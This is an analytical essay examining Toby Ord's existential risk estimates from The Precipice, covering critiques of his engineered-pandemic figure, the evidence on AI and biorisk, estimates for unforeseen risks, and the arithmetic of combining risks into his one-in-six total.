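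The two estimates also cover different outcomes. Fodor's is for extinction, while Ord's also includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a pandemic would not have to kill 99.9999% of people to cause that. But Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery, so this difference probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The disagreement is harder to settle because people who work on biosecurity avoid describing in public how a pathogen might be made more dangerous, in case they help someone to make one. The first commenter warned Fodor that some readers might disagree with him without being able to say why. This caution is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the experts who worry most have strong private reasons or none.

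### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, searched the book's discussion of pandemics passage by passage for an argument that would support 1 in 30. He found familiar facts that sceptics also accept. For example, Ord concludes from the laboratory escapes that even the highest level of biosecurity is not enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as the 1918 flu. Thorstad replies that the 1918 flu was nowhere near an existential catastrophe. He adds that a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, did not mention existential risk, and that the worst case it modelled was 80 million deaths.

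Thorstad thinks Ord's account of the Soviet programme is selective. It includes the number of scientists, the size of the stockpiles and the accidents, but not how far the programme fell short of its aims. He quotes a bioweapons expert who admitted that much about the programme is still unknown, but concluded that in 20 years the Soviets never got a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war, or even a battle. Thorstad also wants more than a sentence on why a state would build a pathogen as a deterrent when nuclear weapons already deter attacks and are much easier to aim.

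Thorstad's most damaging factual criticism concerns Aum Shinrikyo. Ord writes that the cult "sought to bring about the destruction of humanity". An earlier post, *Epistemics* (Thorstad, 2023), cites a book-length study by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. According to Lifton, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, expected to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers and build the world's religious future. The cult's doctors planned to rebuild medicine afterwards. *Epistemics* also points out that a group that wants its members to survive has a harder task than one that wants everybody dead, because whatever protected them, such as a vaccine or a remote island, would probably be available to other people too.

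A group like this could still cause an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if civilisation never recovered, or if its plan went wrong and killed its own members too. But Ord's argument for the estimate depends on people trying to kill everyone, and the cult was his best example. Without it, the book has no clear historical case of an organised group that wanted human extinction and had the skills to attempt it.

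Thorstad goes further and claims that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate, but his own evidence is thin. One commenter counted two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. *Epistemics* asks authors to check the examples they rely on, and a claim about what most experts believe should meet the same standard. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that the surveys can't settle the question either. One of them relied on a dozen graduate students, whom the organisers had chosen partly because they were already concerned about existential risk.

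Steven Byrnes, another commenter, objected that Ord's estimate covers a century, while Thorstad's evidence concerns past and present biology. What amateurs can do now, or what the Soviet Union could do in 1985, may be a poor guide to what people will be able to do in 2085, and nobody can have direct evidence about that yet. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted Thorstad's essay, called this a good point but replied that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve over that period. He expected the risk to rise on balance, but still found the step to Ord's 3% "very ad hoc and opaque".

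A commenter with a doctorate in gene technology, Peeter Laas, thought that efforts to prepare for rare pathogens were the main danger, because they put those pathogens into more laboratories. He cited the anthrax letters of 2001, which contained a strain from a US army laboratory. Jeff Kaufman replied that people in effective altruism who worry about pandemics generally oppose that kind of research too. Laas also expected a home-made weapon to cause at most a regional incident, since the Soviet Union had needed tons of material and elaborate delivery systems. Kaufman answered that this overlooks contagion, which lets a disease spread far beyond the people it first infects.

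Someone else complained that Thorstad calls the estimate extremely high without offering a better one. Thorstad seems to be right that Ord's argument is incomplete, and he doesn't need his own estimate to show it. But that isn't enough to show that Ord exaggerated the risk, because a poorly supported estimate could just as easily be too low.

### Why the treaty may be hard to strengthen

Ord's figure is an all-things-considered estimate, so it depends on how well governments will manage the danger. The main international safeguard is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Ord notes that it had four employees, a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant, and no effective way to verify that countries were complying. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for almost twenty years after signing. Ord recommends raising the convention's budget from $1.4 million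 to $80 million, in line with that of the chemical weapons treaty, and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches.

*Epistemics* argues that this makes the problem look too easy. Countries spent ten years negotiating a stronger version of the convention, and the United States rejected it in 2001. Drug companies fear that inspectors would reveal their trade secrets, armies fear the same for military secrets, and smaller countries fear that others would use inspections as a pretext for sanctions or war, as many believe happened to Iraq. Thorstad presents this as a criticism of Ord, but it is a reason to raise the 1 in 30, because if the treaty is harder to strengthen than Ord supposed, people will probably do less to reduce the risk than he expected.

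### What has changed since 2020

In his 2024 talk, Ord called the changes in pandemic risk "mixed" and saw no clear direction for the overall risk. The best news was about vaccines. When he wrote the book, developing one typically took decades and had never taken less than ten years. Scientists then produced several Covid vaccines within a year, though it had been unclear beforehand whether they could. This should lower the risk estimate, because it shows that one of humanity's defences was stronger than people had thought.

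He was also excited about two protective technologies. The first is sequencing all the genetic material in a sample from a patient or from waste water, which can detect a new pathogen early, perhaps before anyone has symptoms. The second is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Both would work against pathogens that nobody has seen before, whether natural or engineered, and neither requires the public to change its behaviour much. Unlike much biological research, they also help defenders without helping attackers.

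However, Covid also exposed weaknesses in the institutions meant to manage a pandemic, and countries stayed united against it for only a few months. Ord had expected it to act as a warning, but although it killed more than 25 million people by the figure he used, governments in Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. This weak response bears on more than one row of the table, because Ord's total of 1 in 6 assumes that people will respond to alarming events by reducing the risks.

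Ord considered it very plausible that Covid began with an escape from a laboratory, and said that credible investigations were about evenly split. He also described gain-of-function research as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him in the book. Yet he had told his interviewers in 2020 that little of the existential risk came from it. These statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant pandemics that are extreme but not existential. If Covid did escape from a laboratory, accidents of this kind cause far more deaths than the earlier record suggested, but it would not follow that one of them could end civilisation.

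The last change Ord discussed was AI. He thought language models could make it easier for people to learn how to create and release dangerous pathogens. In his view, biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and AI would speed this up rather than create a new kind of risk.

The evidence on how much AI adds to this risk has changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found no sign of an immediate risk from the models of the time. In 2025, AI models scored about 45% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting that usually takes years in a laboratory to learn. Leading virologists scored 22% on questions from their own specialities. The AI company Anthropic has also found that biologists with PhDs do better on tasks relevant to weapons with help from AI, and that the benefit has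 grown with each generation of its models.

These results are a reason for concern about people who already have some training, but they are weaker evidence about novices, who can get a correct answer from an AI and still fail in the laboratory. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. They gave nine reasons, and she concluded that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than people fear. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the evidence for the gravest warnings is limited, and that well-informed people still disagree because there has been no large AI-assisted attack.

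When Ord chose 1 in 30, he already expected biotechnology to become cheaper and easier to use. AI should therefore raise the figure only if it spreads dangerous skills faster than he assumed, or if it helps attackers more than it helps the people who detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

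## Putting numbers on dangers that are vague or not yet imagined

Ord can describe how an AI system might take control or how a small group might release a pathogen, though he can't derive the probability of either. For five other rows in his table, he has less to base an estimate on. He knows the dangers of nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, but has found no clear way for any of them to destroy humanity's potential. "Other anthropogenic risks" combines several speculative dangers into one figure, and "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" covers dangers nobody has thought of.

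### Known dangers with no known path to catastrophe

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and he reaches the three figures in much the same way. He looks for a way each danger could cause extinction or a permanent collapse, finds no convincing one, and then asks how sure he can be that none exists.

After a full-scale nuclear war, soot from burning cities could block sunlight, as dust from a supervolcano would, and cool the Earth for a decade or more. Ord told the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020 that the astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop this theory of nuclear winter, had thought it could lead to extinction. The scientists who study it now don't find that likely. For climate change, Ord looked at the worst outcomes he could find, including 10°C of warming and a release of the carbon stored in permafrost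 and under the ocean. Here too he found it difficult to identify a direct mechanism for extinction. But nuclear winter or warming on this scale would be so fast and severe that he thinks it is hard to be more than 99% confident that humanity would survive.

Ord put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential at 2%, but the figure in the table is only 1 in 1,000 because it also depends on how likely such a war is. He didn't separate these two chances for climate change. As a hypothetical example, a 10% chance of extreme warming and a 1% chance that humanity never recovered from it would also give 1 in 1,000.

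The environmental row is harder to break down because it doesn't centre on a single event. Ord considered specific suggestions, such as the loss of pollinating insects, and couldn't see how they would end civilisation for good. If fresh water ran short, people could desalinate seawater for about $1 per 1,000 litres. Still, he thinks it would be too optimistic to rule out a permanent collapse caused by the pressures people put on the planet. Professional Security, a magazine for security managers, quoted his remark that this could prove the greatest threat of the three, because of "some as yet unknown consequence".

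In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that Ord's estimate for environmental damage was the same as those for nuclear war and climate change, and ten times the one for "naturally" arising pandemics. He suspected the figure was too high, but admitted he had no real argument for this and had spent little time on the question. Ord claims only to give the right order of magnitude, so the three equal figures don't mean he considers the three dangers equally likely to end humanity's potential.

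### Five dangers in one row

Ord's estimate for "other anthropogenic risks" is 1 in 50, which is 20 times his estimate for nuclear war. The row includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments.

A government might impose an unrecoverable dystopia with technology that detects and removes all dissent. Competition might push everyone into a way of life that nobody wants, or people might choose a bad future themselves, for example by permanently failing to recognise some injustice. Ord thinks the risk of this is small in the near future, but that better technology could increase it.

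The main worry about nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building large objects out of tiny parts with every atom in its place. According to Open Philanthropy, which funds research and charities, there is little consensus on whether or when anyone could develop it. If someone did, it would probably make new weapons much easier to design and very cheap to produce in large numbers.

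Microbes from space seem a smaller concern. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS?* (2023) describes how NASA spent much of the 1960s arguing over a plan to keep extraterrestrial life from escaping on Earth. Scientists have found no such life in the Moon rocks, and NASA expects none in the first samples from Mars. Historically, NASA has worried more that exposure to Earth would contaminate the samples and make them hard to interpret.

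Ord gives no separate figures for the five dangers, but Aird pointed out that at least some of them must be well above 1 in 1,000. If each were as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe (1 in 1,000), they would add up to 0.5%, a quarter of the row's 2%. To reach 2%, they must average 0.4%, or 1 in 250, so at least one must be that high. Aird guessed that dystopias and nanotechnology make up most of the 2%. If the other three were each 1 in 1,000, which seems high for microbes from Mars, these two would average 0.85%, or about 1 in 118.

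This holds even if Ord had a few more dangers in mind, since it would take 20 dangers of 1 in 1,000 to add up to the row's 1 in 50. It is less certain given the errors Ord allows for in his caption. If the true figure for the row were a third of 1 in 50, the average for five dangers would be 1 in 750, still above his estimate for nuclear war. But if that estimate were also three times too low, nuclear war could be a greater risk than any of the five.

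Ord's recommendations don't reflect the size of the estimate in this row. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* observes that none of the proposals listed at the end of the book is specific to these five dangers. Nuclear war and climate change have their own proposals. Some of his general proposals, such as scanning the horizon for new risks, would help, and perhaps he knew of no specific ones worth recommending. But a reader who believes the table would expect dystopias, at least, to receive more attention. Aird thought they probably deserved more attention than people concerned about the long-term future were giving them.

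### How Ord reached 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Wiblin asked Ord how anyone could estimate the risk in the table's unforeseen row, when almost by definition nobody can say anything specific about it. Ord replied that it was "very unclear", and that there were roughly two questions to answer: why the figure is so low, and why it is so high.

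Ord also defended a high figure on the grounds that people discovered many of the largest risks only recently. Anyone trying 50 or 100 years ago to name the main risks of the next hundred years would have found it very difficult, and the few attempts people made "didn't do that well". He therefore attributes most of the risk to dangers we can already see, but doesn't think we should attribute almost all of it to them.

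In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines the scientists of 1930 listing the existential risks of the following century. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an online essay, quotes the passage and Ord's note giving the dates. Nuclear weapons would not have been on the list, because scientists discovered fission only in 1938. Genetic engineering came in the 1960s. Scientists began to discuss AI and its risks seriously in the 1950s. A scientist had suggested in 1896 that humans could warm the planet, but the idea gained support only in the 1960s, and few people recognised it as a risk until the 1980s.

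Ord said he was less able to explain why the figure shouldn't be higher. Koehler suggested that the time limit might explain it. Over the next million years, the greatest danger would probably be something nobody has thought of, but a hundred years leaves much less time for such a danger to appear. Ord thought that could be right. He added that there is a decent chance people will start to take existential risk seriously this century, which would lower the risk from every cause, including unknown ones. The essay mentions measures that might do this, such as monitoring systems that detect strange developments early and better risk assessment in new fields of research.

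Wiblin suggested another reason. The table already covers computers under AI, the life sciences under pandemics and physics under nuclear war, which may leave few other fields for new dangers to come from. A commenter on the essay similarly thought that Ord's categories might be broad enough to include most future surprises. For example, scientists did not think of nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983, nearly 40 years after the first atomic bombs, but anyone who estimated the risk from nuclear war in 1950 could have included it without knowing what it was.

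This seems a good reason to keep the figure down, although it is hard to say how far. The essay's writer tried to list every kind of existential risk and gave up after about a dozen, including molecules that disable the machinery of living cells and a worldwide loss of the desire to have children. Many imaginable dangers would clearly fit poorly in the named rows, but being able to imagine a danger is very weak evidence that it will happen.

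### What would favour 1 in 30 over 1 in 300?

Humanity's survival record is evidence about unknown natural hazards but not about technologies that don't exist yet, so the main evidence for this row is the history of discovery. That history suggests that any list of dangers is incomplete, but it doesn't directly give a probability of catastrophe, because none of the dangers missing from the 1930 list has caused one.

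Ord seems to arrive at his estimate for unforeseen risks by asking what share of the total risk has not yet been identified. In his table, unforeseen risks make up about 18% of the sum of the rows. If he had put them at 1 in 300 and changed nothing else, they would make up about 2%, and the other rows would cover 98% of the risk. That looks overconfident, given how much a list made in 1930 would have missed.

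But an 18% share comes to 1 in 30 only because the estimates in the other rows are so high. Someone who agreed with Ord about the share but thought those estimates should be ten times lower would put unforeseen risks at 1 in 300. Fodor could accept everything Ord says about 1930 and still reach a much lower figure, because he thinks the AI and pandemic estimates are hundreds or thousands of times too high.

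Another calculation, also not Ord's, gives the same result. In a note, Ord lists four dangers that the scientists of 1930 would have missed or not taken seriously: nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, AI and global warming. His figures for them average 3.4%, or about 1 in 30. His estimate is therefore what a person would get by expecting one new danger of average size in the next hundred years. AI accounts for about three quarters of that average, and the other three dangers alone average about 1 in 85. If new dangers were only as serious as nuclear war, it would take more than 30 of them to reach Ord's figure.

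With this in mind, some kinds of evidence could help someone choose between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300:

- **How often people discover new dangers.** Going by Ord's dates, scientists had recognised all four by the end of the 1980s. If several more decades passed without an addition of similar size, that would favour the lower figure. The quiet period so far is only weak evidence, because people can be slow to take a danger seriously. The EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction while other nuclear scientists were still dismissing atomic energy. The first bombs followed just over a decade later.
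- **How long a technology takes to become dangerous.** Atomic bombs arrived seven years after the discovery of fission, but AI and genetic engineering have taken more than half a century to become as worrying as they are now. If most new technologies are this slow, many of the dangers people discover after 2060 will mature too late to matter before 2120.
- **Whether dangers look smaller after more study.** The essay considers the possibility that recent dangers look worse mainly because people know less about them. If research brought the AI and pandemic estimates down, the unforeseen row should fall with them.

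The essayist doesn't find the last possibility very convincing, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Those near misses show that at least one modern danger is real, but they give little support to a figure of 1 in 30. Ord already takes the chance of nuclear war seriously, and he puts the existential risk from it at only 1 in 1,000.

An earlier estimate also suggests that the size of the other rows matters more than any disagreement about the unknown. The essay reports that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, in a 2015 review of global risks, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1% over a hundred years. Ord's figure is 33 times higher, but it is about 60% of the sum of his other rows without AI. Pamlin and Armstrong's is more than three times the sum of their estimates for all the named risks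 except AI, for which they gave a range of 0 to 10%. Relative to these known dangers, they were more worried about the unknown than Ord is.

### What leaving these rows out would have implied

The unforeseen and "other" rows together come to about 5.3 percentage points, or 28% of the sum of all the rows. That is more than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics and about 18 times his estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage combined. Fodor (2020) noticed that these two rows make up most of Ord's total beyond AI and engineered pandemics, but he concentrated on the two largest named risks. Ord also concentrated on named risks in his 2024 talk, which covered climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

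If Ord had left both rows out, the sum would have fallen from about 19% to 13.7%, or from roughly 1 in 5 to 1 in 7, which is a small change for estimates this uncertain. But anyone who took the shorter table as a complete account of the risk would in effect have given every unnamed danger a probability of zero, which is much harder to defend than 1 in 30 or 1 in 300. Few authors had tried to estimate the risk from such dangers. The essay cites a 2018 survey of existential risk estimates by Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard, in which only Pamlin and Armstrong gave a figure for unknown risks.

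The rows for unforeseen and "other" risks matter even more to people who think Ord overestimates the risk from AI. If they cut the AI row to 1 in 100 and changed nothing else, these two rows would make up 53% of the sum, which would imply that most existential risk comes from dangers Ord either mentions briefly or can't name. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to reconsider these two rows along with the one for AI.

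## Combining the rows into one in six

The table's eleven rows add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3, but Ord gives the total as 1 in 6, or 16.7%. He acknowledges in the caption that the numbers don't quite add up, partly because making them agree would suggest more precision than he claims, and partly because of how risks combine. He discusses combining risks in the same chapter, and an appendix covers some surprising effects of doing so. The calculations below are not his, but they show that the gap of 2.3 percentage points is easy to explain.

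AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other anthropogenic risks make up 18.7 of the sum's 19.0 percentage points. If the figures in the other seven rows were all three times too low, correcting them would add only about 0.6 points. Ord can give 1 in 6 for both anthropogenic risk and total risk because natural risks add only a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Why the sum can be too high

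Adding the rows gives the right total only if no two of the catastrophes could be on course to happen in the same future. Out of 300 equally likely futures, Ord's figures imply that AI would destroy humanity's potential in 30 and an engineered pandemic would in 10. If the two risks are independent, one future belongs to both groups. Adding 30 and 10 counts that future twice, so the two risks together threaten 39 futures, not 40.

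To combine all the rows on the assumption that they are independent, we can multiply the chances of avoiding each catastrophe and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (0.9 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 0.98 × 0.997) ≈ 0.178

The first four numbers in the brackets are the chances of avoiding catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other anthropogenic risks, and 0.997 is the chance of avoiding it from the remaining seven rows. The total risk is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, whereas the plain sum of the rows would round to 1 in 5. Assuming the risks are independent and rounding normally is therefore enough to produce Ord's figure.

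Humanity can lose its potential only once, so if a pandemic destroyed it in 2060, an AI system could not destroy it again in 2090. Ord's 10% for AI could therefore mean either the chance that AI is what actually ends humanity's potential, or the chance that AI would end it unless something else did so first. The heading "chance within 100 years" fits both meanings. If he means the first, and means the other rows in the same way, the rows can't overlap and should add up exactly to the total. The whole gap between their sum and one in six must then come from rounding and imprecision, which is quite possible, since an AI row of 7.7% would close it. If he means the second, the rows can overlap. The choice between the two meanings changes the total by only about one percentage point.

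### When the risks rise and fall together

The risks are probably not independent, because some of the same things affect many of them. While still writing the book, Ord told MacAskill in a conversation published by the effective altruism conference series EA Global, *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, that his estimate was as low as one in six because he thought there was a good chance that "we get our act together", particularly later in the century. A world that did this would presumably manage AI, biotechnology and new inventions better, so several risks would be high or low together.

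This kind of correlation lowers the total even if every row stays the same. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the bad one, every risk is twice as high as in Ord's table, and in the good one, every risk is zero. The average for each row is still Ord's figure; for AI, it is half of 20% plus half of 0%, or 10%. If the risks are independent within the bad future, the total there is 33.5%, so the overall chance of catastrophe is half of that, or 16.8%.

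The total is a percentage point lower than under full independence because the risks overlap more, which leaves more futures with no catastrophe. In the bad future, AI and an engineered pandemic would both be on course to cause an existential catastrophe about 1.3% of the time, which makes about 0.7% overall. If the two were fully independent, the overall figure would be only about 0.3%.

The two results are very close to Ord's 1 in 3 for business as usual and his 1 in 6 overall. The match is neat, but he did not present either figure as the product of such a calculation, and he surely does not think that a well-run world would face no risk at all. Other assumptions give other totals:

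| How the risks relate to each other | Total | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| No two catastrophes could both be on course | 19.0% | 1 in 5.3 |
| All the risks are independent | 17.8% | 1 in 5.6 |
| Even chance that every risk is 50% higher or 50% lower | 17.6% | 1 in 5.7 |
| Even chance that every risk is doubled or zero | 16.8% | 1 in 6.0 |
| 1 in 4 chance that every risk is four times as high, otherwise zero | 14.8% | 1 in 6.8 |
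| The smaller risks arise only where AI would cause a catastrophe anyway | 10.0% | 1 in 10 |

The first and last lines are the limits, because the total can't be higher than the sum of the rows or lower than the largest row, however the risks relate to each other. The last line is hard to believe, since it would mean that no pandemic could destroy a world that had its AI systems under control. Risks can also be negatively correlated. If progress in AI were very slow, the AI row would shrink, but there would be more time for another catastrophe to happen first, which would push the total back up towards 19.0%.

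Correlation between the rows affects the total much less than the size of the AI estimate does. If the AI figure were three times too high or three times too low, an error Ord allows for in his caption, the total under independence would be about 12% or 36%. Refining the AI estimate would therefore improve the total more than working out how the rows overlap.

### What removing one risk would achieve

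The ten rows other than AI add up to 9.0%, or 8.7% if they are independent. Subtracting the 10% for AI from the total of 16.7% gives 6.7%, which understates these other risks. Under independence, removing the AI risk lowers the total from 17.8% to 8.7%. The fall is 9.1 points rather than 10 because in some of the futures in which AI would have caused a catastrophe, something else would have done so anyway. In the example with two futures, where more of the risks coincide, removing AI lowers the total by only 8.3 points.

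The benefit also depends on which other risks people have already removed. Removing the AI risk would lower the total by 9.4 points if the risk from engineered pandemics were already gone, and by the full 10 if all the other risks were gone. Work on one risk is therefore worth slightly more if people succeed in reducing the others, because a world saved from one catastrophe is then more likely to survive the rest.

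This effect can be large when the risks are high. For example, two independent risks of 50% and 10% give a total risk of 55%. Removing the smaller one lowers the total by 5 percentage points, to 50%, while removing the larger one lowers it by 45 points, to 10%. The larger risk is five times the size of the smaller one, but removing it reduces the total by nine times as much.

The philosopher Adam Elga discussed a similar effect in an online exchange about how to divide effort between risks. In one of his examples, humanity had an 80% chance of surviving one of two risks, and work on that risk raised humanity's overall chance of survival by about 24% more than work on the other did. But he agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%, and noted that Ord's appendix also says the effect hardly matters when all the risks are very close to zero.

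If the risks in Ord's table are independent, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point lowers the total by about 7% more than cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by one point. This difference is small enough to ignore, since a modest difference in how hard the two cuts are to achieve would outweigh it, but the risks in the table are near the size at which it would start to matter.

Comparing risks by how much each adds to the total also assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* argues that this is usually reasonable, because the difference between extinction and permanent collapse is small compared with how far both fall short of a future in which humanity achieves its potential. It mentions two exceptions: a future full of suffering could be much worse than extinction, and, as Ord notes, some risks are more likely in worlds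 where humanity's potential is unusually high. AI is the obvious example, since it creates the largest risk in the table but could also help people achieve far more. If humanity avoided that risk by never building advanced AI, the 9.1-point fall in total risk would not show what it had given up.

### Risk factors, which have no row

Great-power war and the indirect effects of climate change have no rows of their own because Ord treats them as risk factors. The EA Forum defines the opposite, a security factor, as something that makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

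Ord told MacAskill that he took inspiration from the Global Burden of Disease, a study of the causes of death and ill health around the world. Its researchers estimate how much harm each disease does, and separately estimate the harm from smoking or alcohol. Smoking kills people through heart disease, cancer and other illnesses already on the list of diseases, so adding smoking to that list would count the same deaths twice.

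Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he estimates the size of a risk factor by imagining it removed and asking how far total existential risk would fall. For great-power war, he estimated a fall of a tenth of the total, or about 1.7 percentage points. The nuclear row is only 0.1%, so at least 1.6 of those points would have to come from other rows, even if removing great-power war also removed every chance of nuclear war.

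Ord's explanation is that without the threat of such a war, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That could affect almost every risk in the table. If every row were a tenth lower, the total, calculated as if the risks were independent, would fall by 1.7 percentage points, and about half of that would come from AI. Ord also told MacAskill that preventing war is one of the few things people can do about risks they haven't thought of yet. He excluded wars with no real chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, but he thought the Second World War and the Cold War plausibly could have led to one.

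Adding these 1.7 points to the 1 in 6 would be a mistake. Ord's figures are all-things-considered estimates, so the AI and pandemic rows should already include the risk from a possible war between great powers. The climate row leaves out the indirect effects of climate change, but these should also already be included in the rows for the catastrophes they make more likely.

Risk factors also overlap. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a great-power war breaks out and a treaty fails. Preventing the war would remove the whole risk, and so would saving the treaty, so each factor is responsible for 100% of it. Ord warned that the shares of different risk factors therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and that once people have eliminated one factor, eliminating a second may reduce risk by less than estimated.

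Ord was more doubtful about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters together would cause an existential catastrophe but neither would alone. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, so such a combination would matter only if one disaster made the other much more likely. Ord imagined a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that multiplied some other risk by ten. This would raise the average risk from "naturally" arising pandemics by 45%, but because that risk is only 1 in 10,000, the increase is less than 0.005 percentage points.

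Koehler took this to mean that a risk factor does most of its damage by increasing the largest risks. Ord suggested that ordinary climate change might strain governments and international institutions enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. If his rows already include that strain, removing it would lower the total by about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the top of the range he guessed for climate change as a risk factor. Ord said he was only sketching combinations of numbers, and would have liked to see others make the strongest case they could. He noted that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

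Wiblin suspected that people are too easily convinced by stories in which several things go wrong, because extra details make a story more vivid even as they make it less likely. Ord thought Wiblin could be right, but was wary of dismissing an argument by naming a bias that might explain it. Wiblin's point seems stronger against particular double catastrophes than against risk factors in general, since the claim that war makes many dangers somewhat worse does not depend on one precise chain of events.

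Ord called the idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation" because almost anything people value, including better education, might turn out to be a security factor. People who care about existential risk could use the idea to justify work they wanted to do anyway and that plenty of others already do, while neglecting the specific risks that hardly anyone works on. Even a very large factor can be a poor choice to work on if so many things influence it that one person's work makes almost no difference.

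### Was the total built from the rows?

Ord already had his total in 2018. When MacAskill asked him for the overall chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, he said "something like a one in six chance". Asked for a breakdown, he put AI at about 10%, biological risks at about 5%, and nuclear war and climate change each below 1%. He said the remainder would be mostly unknown risks, and wondered aloud whether he should give those a higher probability.

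Ord kept the total at one in six, but in the book he gave more of it to risks other than AI and engineered pandemics. His earlier estimates of 10% for AI and about 5% for biological risks would have left between 1.7% and 2.5% for everything else, depending on how far the risks overlap. In the book's table, these other risks add up to about 5.7%. His estimate for engineered pandemics fell from about 5% to 3.3%, but this may not have been a real change of mind, because he had also told MacAskill that the biological risk might be as little as a quarter of the AI risk.

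This suggests that Ord estimated the total at least partly separately from the rows. In the same conversation he gave a reason for the total that does not rely on a list of risks. He thought humanity had faced about a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in the twentieth century. He expected the twenty-first century to be more dangerous because he believes humanity's power is outgrowing its wisdom, and the twenty-second to be more dangerous still if nothing changed. This argument supports a figure above 1 in 100, but it fits 1 in 20 or 1 in 3 about as well as 1 in 6.

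There is also some evidence that Ord built the total from the rows. In the chapter, he estimates the particular risks and combines them into a single figure. When Wiblin read out the table and said that adding everything together gave one in six, Ord did not correct him. The numbers Wiblin read out add up to 16.9% with the lower of his rough figures for the last two rows, 1 in 30, but the table puts those rows higher. The unchanged total doesn't prove much, because the revised rows still give 17.8% if the risks are independent, which rounds to 1 in 6.

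Ord most likely had a rough total in mind before he settled the rows, and was satisfied when the combined rows roughly matched it. If so, the match shows that his beliefs are consistent, but it adds very little evidence that the total is right, since he reached both by thinking about the same dangers.

It also affects how a reader should treat the total after changing a row. A reader who put AI at 1 in 100 and accepted the rest of the table would get a total of 9.6%, or about 1 in 10, if the risks are independent. A reader who found the argument about power and wisdom more convincing than any of the rows might instead keep the total near 1 in 6 and conclude that the risk must come from somewhere else.

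## Comparing the figures with other estimates

The main way left to check Ord's estimates is to compare them with other people's. The fit between the rows of his table and his total can't show whether he is right, and neither will events. His figures give humanity a 5 in 6 chance of reaching 2120 with its potential intact, so a safe century would be the likely result whether the true risk was 1 in 6 or 1 in 600.

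### Matching the event, the date and the assumptions

*The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about a 2022 forecasting tournament, misstates Ord's estimate when comparing it with another. The post says he estimated a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, and compares this with a median of 1% from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which people might survive, and it covers the period to 2120.

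Dates are easy to adjust. Aird lists an estimate of 19% for the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, and converts it to a full century by assuming that the risk is the same every year:

1 − (1 − 0.19)^(100/92) ≈ 0.205, or 20.5%

Converting Ord's total to the 80 years to 2100 gave about 1 in 7, and the same method reduces his 10% for AI to 8.1%. If the danger grows over the century, as Ord expected in 2020, the figures to 2100 should be somewhat lower than these.

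To convert an estimate of existential catastrophe into an estimate of extinction, a reader would need to know what share of existential catastrophes kill everyone, and Ord doesn't give one. A reader can still work out what share would make two estimates agree, and then judge whether that share is plausible.

The assumptions have to match too. Ord's 1 in 3 is the figure to compare with an estimate that assumes business as usual, and his 1 in 6 with one that allows for people's efforts to reduce the risk.

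### The 2008 survey and Aird's database

The 19% is the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom carried out at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total is similar and that both figures are subjective. When converted to a full century, the survey's figure is slightly higher than Ord's, even though extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe and Ord's total covers them all.

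Ord and the survey's respondents reached about the same total, but their estimates for individual dangers differ so much that this agreement does little to confirm the reasoning on either side. The survey's median was 5% for superintelligent AI, half of Ord's figure. It was also 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, whereas Ord gives only 2% to nanotechnology and four other dangers together. The median for nuclear war was 1%, ten times Ord's figure, and for the worst engineered pandemic it was 2%, a little below his.

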